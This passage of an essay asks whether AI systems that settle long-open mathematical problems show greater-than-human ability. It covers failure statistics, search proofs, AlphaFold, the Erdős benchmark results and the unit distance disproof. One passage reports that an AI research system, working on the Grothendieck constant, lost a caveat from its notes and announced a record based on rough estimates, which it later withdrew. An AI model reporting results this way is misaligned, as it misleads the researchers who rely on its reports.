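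Success is likelier in the last row, despite more past failure, because ten times 50,000 is a vast amount of work and would cover half of what remains of the range. A lower maximum for D also raises both figures, since it leaves fewer ways for a problem to be solvable only with a very large amount of work.

The inference is stronger if "more than human" means above human reach. Suppose people will never spend more than 50,000 researcher-years on the problem. On the original figures, the chance that this would not be enough was 44% at the start and rises to 65% after the failure, which is a serious reason to doubt that people will solve the problem. But 35 percentage points of that 65% cover cases where human-level effort would eventually work with enough of it, so only the remaining 30 points come from a need for greater ability.

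We would learn even less from failure if the chance of success were known and the same every year. Suppose people have a 1% chance of solving a problem each year. After a century without a solution, their chance of solving it in the next ten years is still just under 10%, as it was at the start. We learn about the problem's difficulty from the century of failure only if we are unsure of the rate. If we had thought 1% a year and 0.1% a year equally likely, a hundred years of failure would make the lower rate 71% likely.

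### How long conjectures stay open

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal, reports how AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to measure that rate. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. To account for conjectures that were still open, it used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that does the same for patients still alive when a study ends. The share of conjectures still unsolved fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years.

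Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia and could date 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. A constant 1% chance of being settled each year fitted most of the data reasonably well. That means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69 years, well below the half-life of 117 years that AI Impacts found.

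Neither number is very reliable. Wikipedia lists conjectures that people remember, and Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, or a hard one because it was hard. Hisano and Sornette think that their list omits many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few decades. They also found that three other kinds of distribution fitted about as well, and they judged the data too poor to support a meaningful conclusion. They still made a best guess, which was a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Nobody did, but that is only weak evidence against a 41% forecast.

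A conjecture's age may still be evidence of its difficulty even if the chance of solving it each year is constant, because the number of mathematicians has grown. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. If the work on each conjecture also grew at that rate, total effort would double roughly every 35 years. A constant chance per year would then be a constant chance per doubling of effort, which is close to what Cotton-Barratt's model predicts.

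At 1% a year, each doubling would have about a 30% chance of success. That is much higher than the 7.5% the formula gives when b is 10,000 times z, or the 10% baseline in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on choosing which problems to work on. Famous conjectures may be easier than the worked example assumes, they may attract more than their share of new mathematicians, or the list may make them look easier than they are.

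A field tends to solve its easier problems first, so its open problems are probably harder on average than its solved ones. But they need not be much harder. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with 100 problems, each 5% more difficult than the one before, whose researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems. After 1,000 units of effort, they have solved 58. The 59th is still open, although it is only 5% harder than the 58th.

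### When failure is stronger or weaker evidence

The calculation treats all 500 researcher-years alike, but they rarely are. We learn much more from many serious attempts by different methods than from the same number by one method. If researchers used most of the 500 years to repeat an idea that had already failed, the useful total might be closer to 50, and the chance that the problem is beyond human-level effort would be 25% instead of 30%. Mowshowitz's point about shared blind spots suggests that this repetition is common.

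Sometimes mathematicians can prove that a method will never work, which is better evidence than any number of failed attempts to use it. Friedlander gives the example of the parity phenomenon, which limits what sieves, a class of methods for picking out primes, can prove. Jing-run Chen used a sieve to show that, for infinitely many primes p, the number p − 2 has at most two prime factors. Reducing two factors to one would prove the twin prime conjecture, but the parity phenomenon prevents anyone from doing so with the same approach.

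Such a proof shows that people need a new idea, but they may still be able to find one. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, and later Zhang, made progress by no longer requiring the two primes to differ by exactly 2. A proven limit also helps explain the earlier failures. If everyone who tried before was using a method that could not have worked, their failure does not show that they were unable to find another.

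Neglect is the most obvious reason that long failure can be weak evidence of difficulty, as with the forgotten Erdős problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao says that searching long lists of problems for easy ones is "tedious and thankless and not something humans want to do." If people have spent only five researcher-years on a problem, their failure raises the 20% chance to just 22%, however old the problem is.

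Poor incentives can have the same effect on a famous problem. Huang returned to the sensitivity conjecture whenever he had published a paper, but each time he eventually gave up and went back to what he called "some more realistic problem". That was sensible for a young mathematician who needed results, but if many mathematicians do the same, many able people can fail to solve a problem without any of them working on it for long. However, experts' reluctance to work on a problem can itself be a sign that it is hard, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

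When a new tool arrives, old failures become much less informative, since they show only how hard the problem was without it. After Maynard circulated his proof about prime gaps, mathematicians quickly found a dozen or more uses for his ideas on other questions, according to Friedlander. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a similar burst after a more recent result, when related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within a few days. The relevant measure of effort on a problem that such a tool might solve is how much work people have done since the tool appeared. If five people have each tried it for a year, the total is five person-years, even if their predecessors spent 500 years without it.

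## How a system can succeed without being abler than the best humans

Suppose the record of failure convinces us that mathematicians, working as they do now, will never solve some problem. By premise 3, any system that solves it must be abler than they are. This follows if premise 2 is literally true and the problem needs more ability than they have. But we can't observe how much ability a problem needs, only that people failed and a machine succeeded, and machines differ from mathematicians in other ways. A program may run very fast or in thousands of copies, it may have taken in more of the literature than any person could read, and it does not get bored. Any of these differences might let it succeed where the field has failed, even if it is no abler than the best individual.

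### Speed and numbers

Speed is most useful on problems that a person could solve by thinking for long enough. A system that thought like a good mathematician but a thousand times faster would do forty years of work in about fifteen days. It could also do work in which each step depends on the one before, which is hard to divide among a team.

Thinking faster doesn't shorten the time a project spends waiting for other things, such as experiments. Rob Bensinger and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, accept this in their essay *The Problem*. They write that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, because it would still have to run tests. If a ten-year project includes a year of waiting for experiments, faster thinking alone can't finish it in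 less than a year. They add that fast thinkers could plan carefully enough to need fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do. Pure mathematics needs almost no experiments, so speed should help more there than in medicine. But speed doesn't help a solver who would never have had the right idea.

Running many copies of an AI system suits problems that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a group has to divide up the task and spend time communicating, while a single fast thinker does not. If each step of a proof can't begin until the previous one is finished, a thousand copies will take about as long as one.

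Copies can also make separate attempts at the whole problem. If each has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred will succeed. If all the copies think alike, they will succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 1%. Copies of the same AI model fall somewhere in between. Chance variation leads them to try different approaches, but they had the same training and will tend to overlook the same things. A hundred mathematicians from different schools would probably vary more.

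It isn't clear that adding more scientists has helped human science much either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew about as fast, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He thought this was because the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and nobody in the discussion had data that could settle the question. The answer matters for AI because copies of a program might share results much better than people do, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

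### Wide reading

A language model trained on much of the published literature has been exposed to most branches of mathematics, which no mathematician has time to study. This helps when the pieces of a solution already exist in separate fields or in forgotten papers. Wiles happened to know both of the areas he needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a model with such broad training would not depend on that kind of luck. Broad training stops helping when a piece is missing from the literature, as modularity lifting was until Wiles invented it.

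Some evidence suggests that AI systems use links between fields. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI work on 11 problems with 58 papers by mathematicians on the same problems. The problems include the unit distance conjecture and the Millennium problem about fluid flow. Ding matched each AI document with up to five human papers of similar length, making 31 comparisons. A text classifier, trained on other papers to distinguish cross-disciplinary from single-field work, then scored every document. For each problem, Ding took the difference between the average AI and human scores and divided it by the standard deviation of the human scores (a measure of how much they varied). Ding then averaged the results over all 11 problems.

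The AI accounts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher for links across fields (95% interval 0.17 to 1.46). According to other classifiers, they also put more emphasis on having solved the problem and less on explaining methods, stating limits and raising new questions.

I would not build much on these numbers, and neither should anyone else.

Five of the problems had only one human paper each, and a single paper's scores have no standard deviation to divide by. The unit distance conjecture is one of these five, although mathematicians had written many papers about it. Ding had complete AI texts for only five problems. For the problems with complete texts, the interval for cross-field links ran from −0.41 to 1.55, so the true difference could be zero.

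Even a solid result would provide little evidence of how the systems reasoned. Ding acknowledges that the study compares how work is presented publicly and does not observe the thinking behind it. A write-up usually leaves out failed attempts, and a company announcing a breakthrough has reason to stress how widely its system explored. A system that did connect two fields may simply have read about both, and it would be more capable than mathematicians only if it was better at seeing the connection.

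### Search and patience

Machines were settling long-unsolved problems by search well before language models existed. In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here + stands for "or" and n for "not". Neither man could prove it. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues, but it stayed open until October 1996, when William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory solved it with a program called EQP. The program repeatedly combined equations to derive new ones. McCune (1996) reports in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that the successful search took about eight days on one processor and about 30 megabytes of memory.

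EQP had a lot of human help. In the early 1980s S. Winker proved by hand that the conjecture follows if some C and D exist for which n(C + D) = n(C), a much weaker condition. EQP only had to derive that condition. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, finding a proof took fourteen searches, each lasting several days. One shortcut considered only the simplest ways of combining two equations. In some cases this cut the possibilities from millions to tens, but it could have excluded every proof. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's remark that the work was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". McCune watched the output, adjusted the settings and ran the program again.

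Twenty years later, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used far more computing on a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. The problem was whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

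A computer can check a valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Proving that no colouring works for 7,825 means ruling out more than 10²³⁰⁰ possibilities, which the team reduced to just under a trillion with a few mathematical tricks, according to the science magazine Cosmos. For example, the two colours are interchangeable, so the team could fix the colour of one number and halve the work. They then split the problem into a million independent pieces, which 800 processor cores worked through in about two days. A single core would have needed more than four years. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and a person would take 10 billion years to read it, according to *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read* (2016). Heule and colleagues write that proofs of this kind look to a human like "a giant heap of random information".

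A patient student could check any single step of either proof. EQP and the colouring program succeeded by taking an enormous number of such steps, so they contributed effort. Most of the ability came from the people who found Winker's condition and worked out how to divide up the colouring problem.

Search works only if a computer can test each candidate quickly and there are few enough candidates to get through. Each extra number doubles the possible colourings, so 800 cores would have been useless without the tricks that reduced the number of colourings to check.

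A patient system can succeed without an exhaustive search. It can look through hundreds of neglected conjectures for easy ones, as Aletheia did, or work through a long calculation that no mathematician would want to start. But a person or the system has to know which tedious work would solve the problem.

### Uneven strengths

MIRI expects weak AI systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". A system that is less able than the best humans overall can still solve a problem that defeated them if it happens to be good at the step where they got stuck. It will fail if the problem also needs something it does badly. A model that learned from human writing may also have picked up some human blind spots.

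The best-known case is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines the shape it folds into. Researchers had failed for half a century to predict the shape from the order, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in an experiment called CASP. Teams receive the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently found or are about to find, but have not published, and have three weeks to submit predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains.

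AlphaFold2 entered the fourteenth round, in 2020. Its summed score was 244.0 and the next-best team's was 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of protein modelling. Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the entries, called the result an "astonishing breakthrough".

DeepMind's AlphaFold2 depended on data that other people had spent decades collecting. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. Related sequences from different species therefore contain clues to the shape, and known structures can serve as templates, as *Starting at Go* describes. DeepMind's paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, attributes progress with evolutionary methods partly to the steady growth of the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures. AlphaFold2 was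 much better than people or earlier programs at extracting the patterns in this data.

Premise 3 is true of AlphaFold2, at least for protein structure prediction. MIRI cites this as a field where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. But AlphaFold2, EQP and the colouring program could each do almost nothing beyond their own task, and none of them could read a research paper.

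That has changed now that general-purpose models solve research problems. McCune had to put the question into a form EQP could use and steer the search. Jedlička argues in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that with today's agents, the scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Such a system can read the literature, write its own search program and divide the work among copies of itself. We can therefore infer more about what else a system can do from its success than we could in 1996, but less about why it succeeded, because outsiders can't easily see which of these advantages made the difference.

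### Which kind of "superhuman"

None of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence fits the older programs. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives his definition of the collective form as a system that vastly outperforms any existing one "across many very general domains". EQP was superhuman in one very small domain.

In premise 3, "abler than humans" should mean quality superintelligence or something on the way to it, since speed and numbers only supply effort. Premise 4 is about danger, which speed and numbers can also create. MIRI sets a minimum for what a superintelligence could do by imagining a small nation of brilliant human scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. None of those scientists is abler than a human, but most people would still be nervous about having them as an enemy. Showing that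 a system succeeded through effort therefore defeats premise 3 without showing that the system is safe. The danger depends a great deal on how much effort the system used, and 800 processor cores running for two days supply far less than MIRI's imagined nation would.

Bostrom also thought that the three forms would converge. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, quotes his claim that any of them could "over time, develop the technology necessary to create any of the others", and calls this an odd conclusion. If Bostrom is right, a fast enough system could eventually build a more capable one and use it to solve the problem. But this would take time, so a system with three days and a fixed budget has to solve a conjecture with the abilities it already has, unless its task is to improve AI.

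### Problems that only greater ability would solve

Some problems may require a single mind to hold an idea that no human has ever had. *Superintelligence 5* explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. A million chimpanzees could not prove that there are infinitely many primes, no matter how long or how well they worked together. Perhaps some open problems are as far beyond us as that proof is beyond them. Nobody could divide such a problem among ordinary researchers, because seeing how to divide it would require the missing idea. Extra copies would not help, and premise 3 would be correct.

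Some problems could require ideas beyond human reach. But people, unlike chimpanzees, can get past the limits of a single mind by writing things down and inventing definitions that let the next generation treat a difficult idea as a simple one. Wiles, for example, did not have to invent elliptic curves and modular forms before he could connect them. Nobody knows whether this process can eventually reach every idea, and a long-unsolved problem might need one that it can't reach.

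The most direct way to tell whether a system succeeded through effort or greater ability is to vary the two separately. After an abler model solves a problem, researchers could give a weaker model the same problem with ten times the budget, then a hundred times. If the weaker model's partial results keep improving and it eventually succeeds, effort was enough. If it always gets stuck at the same point and the abler model usually gets past it, greater ability is the better explanation, although a still larger budget might have worked. Researchers would need records of the failed runs as well as the successful one.

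How hard a proof is to follow is a poor guide to the ability needed to find it. The 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers is too long for people to read, but it contains no deep idea. Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture is easy to follow, but it may have taken great ability to find, since experts had missed it for decades.

Before publishing a proof found by its AI system, a company could give a few specialists one sentence about the approach that worked and see whether they can finish the proof. If they finished it in a month, they already had the ability and had lacked only the right approach. If they could not finish it even with the hint, the case that the system has greater ability would be much stronger.

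## How often AI systems solve open mathematical problems

Famous successes don't show how often AI systems solve open problems, because companies choose which results to publish. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that developers often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used and how much people helped. Solving ten problems out of twelve would be much more remarkable than solving ten out of twelve thousand.

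Counts of published results don't show how often AI systems solve problems that humans have long failed to solve. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of mathematics papers that made substantial use of AI, lists 717 records of named open problems, of which 103 remain open and 93 are partly resolved. AI did not solve all of the other 521. The oldest entry in the survey's table of fully resolved problems is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. In addition, 36 of the 717 records concern problems first posed in 2026, so humans had not had long to work on them.

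### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

To measure a success rate, testers have to choose the problems before they know the results. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom went through the 652 open problems on his website and picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each had to be good enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal. He admits that the choice was personal. Seven of the problems, for example, are about Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his. The final list had 65 problems, which became 68 conjectures in Lean because a few had several parts.

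Each model worked without human guidance or internet access. It had Lean, other mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. It could try each conjecture once, and it succeeded only if a separate program confirmed that it had proved or disproved exactly the statement it was given.

In a test by Adamczewski and Bloom, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a success rate of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

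At $300 each, 68 attempts would cost $20,400. Two succeeded, a rate of 3%, which works out to about $10,000 per solution. This estimate assumes that every attempt stopped at $300, but the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a third conjecture that Astra had settled for $405.

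The 3% is also very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. A true rate between about 0.4% and 10% would fit the result, which puts the cost of a solution between roughly $3,000 and $80,000.

The extra attempts outside the fixed budget brought Astra's total to five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
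| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. The researchers spent some of that money solving problems 74 and 126 repeatedly. They also completed 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the other 63 conjectures.

The table shows that the $10,000 is only an average over the whole list. If every attempt on every conjecture had a 3% chance, Astra would almost never have solved one conjecture in all six attempts. Spending $10,000 on problem 74 would probably produce dozens of disproofs, while spending it on most of the others would probably produce nothing.

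At least two of the five problems had been open for decades. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The first n powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had reduced the largest number to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that it can be made smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees inside networks, dates from 1962. Astra proved it by counting the same collection of objects in two ways, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

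The 63 failures show only what one model could not do under these conditions. Astra may have found correct arguments that it could not turn into Lean code, especially where they relied on standard results missing from Lean's library. The failures also do not show that the conjectures need more than human ability, since a machine's failure to prove a conjecture is no stronger evidence of that than a mathematician's failure.

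Many of the failures were also out of date within weeks. On October 6th, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Epoch AI has since noted on its benchmark page that the release solved many of the 68. OpenAI withdrew some of the papers within two days, according to a Retraction Watch report listed in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Even so, many of the conjectures that remained unsolved in September were not far beyond AI.

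### Success rates on other lists

The success rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen. In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten questions they had already answered but never published. Tao reports that at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable proof for seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Each question was certain to have a fairly short proof, because someone had already written one.

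The rates are much lower on open problems. Aletheia produced five apparently new solutions from 700 problems, a rate of 0.7%, although many of the 700 were easier than anything on Bloom's list. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe a search in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by then. The agent settled nine, or 2.5%, but some of these were variants or parts of the same problem, and it unambiguously settled only four of Erdős's problems.

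*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a formula for a number that people can only approximate. Most models scored below 10%, and these scores slightly overstate their success on open problems because the list includes some solved ones for calibration. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol found three new results each.

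These rates can't be combined into a single base rate because the lists differ in difficulty, the testers had different budgets, and some testers accept a numerical match while others require a formal proof. But on every list of open problems here, the AI systems failed to solve the great majority.

### Open on a website, solved in a library

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). The model had found the solutions in published papers, and Weil soon deleted the post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said he hadn't known about those papers.

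Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke give a more careful account of the search in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list ten problems for which the model found a published solution and ten others on which it found significant partial progress. At the end of that month, Bloom's website still listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Finding the papers was useful because mathematicians had wasted much effort on problems that others had already solved.

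These ten problems are the extreme case of why long failure is weak evidence that a problem is too hard for people. Someone who saw them listed as open for decades might have drawn that conclusion, when people had already solved them. Other lists have also presented solved problems as open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a newer collection of research problems, dropped a question about groups when the answer was found in the literature.

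Many of the problems that really are open are neglected. Bloom's website now has dozens of AI-written proofs, and Tao says that no expert has yet volunteered to check a substantial number of them. Reading a proof takes far less time than looking for one, so if mathematicians won't read these, they probably didn't spend years working on the problems.

On April 16th, 2026, Bloom listed ten of Erdős's problems that mathematicians had studied intensively for decades, including the unit distance problem. He was replying to some people who had overcorrected and decided that all of Erdős's problems were trivial.

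### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs. Erdős showed that a square grid of the right size does slightly better, with about n to the power 1 + c/log log n pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is too high to rule out that he was wrong.

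In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that he was. Nine mathematicians checked its work and wrote a simpler version, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, describe. The construction starts from the reason why Erdős's grid works:

1. Two points on a grid are √m apart if the horizontal gap a and the vertical gap b between them satisfy a² + b² = m.
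2. Some numbers m are the sum of two squares in many different ways, so a large grid contains many pairs of points that are √m apart. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √m, all those pairs become one unit apart.
3. Mathematicians can treat the grid points as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems, called number fields, which include the roots of more complicated equations.
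4. It used an endless sequence of ever larger number fields, which a known theorem guarantees. Each one gives a grid in many dimensions, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives the points.

The number of unit distances is then at least n^(1+ε), where ε is a positive number that does not shrink as n grows. In one example the mathematicians worked out, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is very small, but any such ε is enough to disprove the conjecture.

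The model's proof was correct but more complicated than necessary. It controlled the behavior of many different primes in the larger number fields. Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that a single prime is enough. The others explained how the construction relates to earlier work, some of which the model's paper had not properly cited.

#### What the mathematicians made of it

All nine were impressed, but they explain the long failure differently. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. In his view, the AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do", whatever the reasons for their failure.

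Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that people could have found the counterexample. She believes that if experts like the nine who studied the model's solution had been brought together a month earlier to look for one, and had spent as long on the search as they later spent on the solution, they would have succeeded. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group, because most experts thought the conjecture was true.

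Bloom's explanation is similar. To find the construction, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. Few people would meet all four conditions. Erdős always believed his conjecture, and most of the work on it had probably gone into trying to prove it. On this account, people failed for eighty years mainly because they were trying to prove something false. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

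Jacob Tsimerman's experience makes Wood's view harder to accept, since he had looked for a counterexample. He worked briefly with number fields of limited size, without success. He had thought of letting the size grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explains that the approach looked unpromising because the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid gives the same bound in every number field, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Arul Shankar goes further and says that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Still, Tsimerman's short attempt doesn't refute Wood, who was imagining a team of experts with a clear goal.

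Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news as saying that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering if it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer reaching by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the counterexample, the first hint would be to look for one, and a later hint would be to try number fields of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and that a proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about a related problem would have needed quite a bit more. He admits that he is "speculating wildly".

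Nobody can now run Wood's experiment, because the experts know the answer, but the model's working notes provide some evidence. According to Shankar, the model quickly ran through a vast array of ideas, and most of its thinking went into looking for a counterexample. When it reached the crucial idea, it slowed down and worked out the proof methodically. A team of patient people might have matched the effort of running through the ideas, but recognising the right one took ability, and Tsimerman's account suggests that this was not easy even for an expert. That makes the model a strong mathematician, at least on this problem, but doesn't make it better than the best individual.

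### How much people helped

The unit distance model and the systems in FrontierMath Erdős received a problem and worked alone until they had a proof or gave up. In other cases people did more, so a success shows less about what the AI could have done by itself.

In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, together produced a proof in Lean for Erdős problem 728. People were needed mainly at the end, when a mathematician named Sothanaphan translated the proof into an argument that people could read (Moradifam, 2026, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*).

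AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly modifies computer programs that build mathematical objects and keeps the ones that score best. People do much of the early work by finding problems whose answers a computer can score and deciding how to score them. Tao and three colleagues tried the system on 67 problems. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved on several.

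People were most involved in the work on the Grothendieck constant, where they steered the research throughout. Some optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so computer scientists solve an easier version that overestimates the answer. For one important family of problems, the Grothendieck constant is the largest factor by which the overestimate can exceed the true answer. Nobody knows its exact value, and until mid-2026 mathematicians knew only that it lay between about 1.677 and 1.782.

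Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, describe a system that worked on the Grothendieck constant from June 16 to July 24. One model did the mathematics, another wrote and ran programs, and the system kept written reports as its memory. It used about 240 sessions and $5,400 worth of calls to the first model. The researchers gave it about 40 instructions.

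The researchers' most important instruction came in session 18. The system had tried six approaches to lowering the upper limit, all of which failed for the same reason, and was starting a seventh. The researchers told it to stop and prove that the obstacle was unavoidable, since a known theorem would turn such a proof into a better lower limit. The instruction contained no new mathematics, and the original problem statement had suggested the idea. After two more changes of direction from the researchers, the system proved that the constant is at least 6π/11, or about 1.7135. That was the largest improvement in the lower limit in more than forty years.

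Li and colleagues concluded that the system was very good at carrying out a plan but much worse at choosing one. It was also bad at keeping track of what it had established. In session 4 it built a quick way to estimate scores, with a warning that the estimates were only good enough for exploration. The warning disappeared as the system rewrote its notes, and in session 44 it reported a record based on one of those estimates. It later had to withdraw the claim.

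The researchers and the AI beat the field's record together. This doesn't show that the AI was more capable than the researchers, because at the decisive moment they saw what to do next and the AI didn't.

### What forecasters missed

Bloom expected AI to make progress eventually on at least a couple of the ten problems in his April list, but he did not expect it to settle the unit distance conjecture a month later. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he said the best models surpassed him on some tasks. OpenAI's researchers were surprised in September when their agents produced a claimed solution to one of the Millennium problems.

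One reason for these misses is that people judged a problem's difficulty by how long it had gone unsolved. That is a poor measure if they were all trying to prove something false. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

Another reason is that AI systems don't need to solve the particular problem a forecaster has in mind. A mathematician picks a few questions and studies them deeply, but as Daniel Litt points out in the *Remarks* paper, the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists of problems. Suppose there are 300 famous open problems and a new model has an independent 1% chance of solving each. It then has a 95% chance of solving at least one. A forecaster could be right that each problem was very hard for AI and still be badly wrong about when AI would first solve one.

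The models also improved quickly. In the FrontierMath Erdős test, only the newest of the five models solved any problems, so a forecaster who had tested only the four older models would have measured a success rate of zero.

A solved problem is good evidence that a model can do more mathematics of that kind, but weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics. Litt wrote that AI had so far had minimal impact on his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where people tend to work on long programmes instead of single problems. He expected that to change soon.

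Solving a problem is even weaker evidence of ability outside mathematics. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* notes that the models involved are often general-purpose ones with no special mathematical training. Even so, a model that does better at mathematics doesn't always do better at other tasks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on an index that combines many tests. For software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although Fable 5.1 settled none of the 68 Erdős conjectures.

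### Why time horizons don't help

Forecasters often track AI progress by a model's *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks. A model has a time horizon of four hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take those people four hours.

We can't measure an unsolved problem's length by how long people take to solve it, because no person has solved it. The time people have spent on it so far is only a minimum, and we rarely know even that. Using calendar time instead would give the unit distance conjecture a length of eighty years. A model that solved it would then seem to have a time horizon of decades, even if it failed on nearly everything else of that length.

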